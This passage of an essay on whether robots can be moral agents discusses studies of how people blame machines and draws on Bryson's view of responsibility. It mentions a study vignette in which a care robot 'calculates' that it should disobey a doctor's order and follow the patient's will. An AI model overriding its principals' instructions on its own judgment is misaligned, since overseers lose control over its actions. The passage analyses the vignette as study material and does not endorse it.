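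The stories describe robots that already have much of the agency in question. In one, the robot "calculates" that it is better to disobey the doctor and follow the patient's will. Anyone who accepts this is judging a robot that can weigh a patient's wishes against an order, so their answer is not evidence that a real robot can. Another reason for caution is that people judged nurses less favorably when the patient died, even though the story never linked the death to the nurses' conduct.

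How people judge machines also seems to depend on how much mind they think the machines have, and they can be wrong about that. Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* describes a paper in which Bigman, Gray and two colleagues discuss how people will hold increasingly autonomous robots responsible for harm. If a manufacturer gave its robot a worried face and a warmer voice, patients might praise or blame it more, even though it could respond to no more moral reasons than before. If moral agency is a capacity, we have to look for it by checking how the robot behaves when the reasons change.

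If a moral agent is whatever a society holds responsible, these findings matter more, because people's attitudes then help decide whether machines are moral agents. So far, the findings suggest partial recognition. People apply moral norms to the actions of machines, as they do to those of dogs. But they mostly prefer that machines not make grave decisions, and they see less virtue and vice in machines. The care home residents held humans responsible. This is close to the position Bryson recommends.

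Answers to a questionnaire fall short of recognition by a society. Courts, employers and families confer responsibility over years and have to live with the consequences, unlike participants in a ten-minute experiment. Attitudes may also change as people get used to working beside robots. Gamez and colleagues note that on "relational" views, which base membership of the moral community on how others relate to a being, virtuous machines would already belong to that community, if only weakly.

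If most people came to blame ward robots and the law followed them, Bryson could still say that society had made a mistake. She would probably also ask how much hospitals and manufacturers had saved in compensation.
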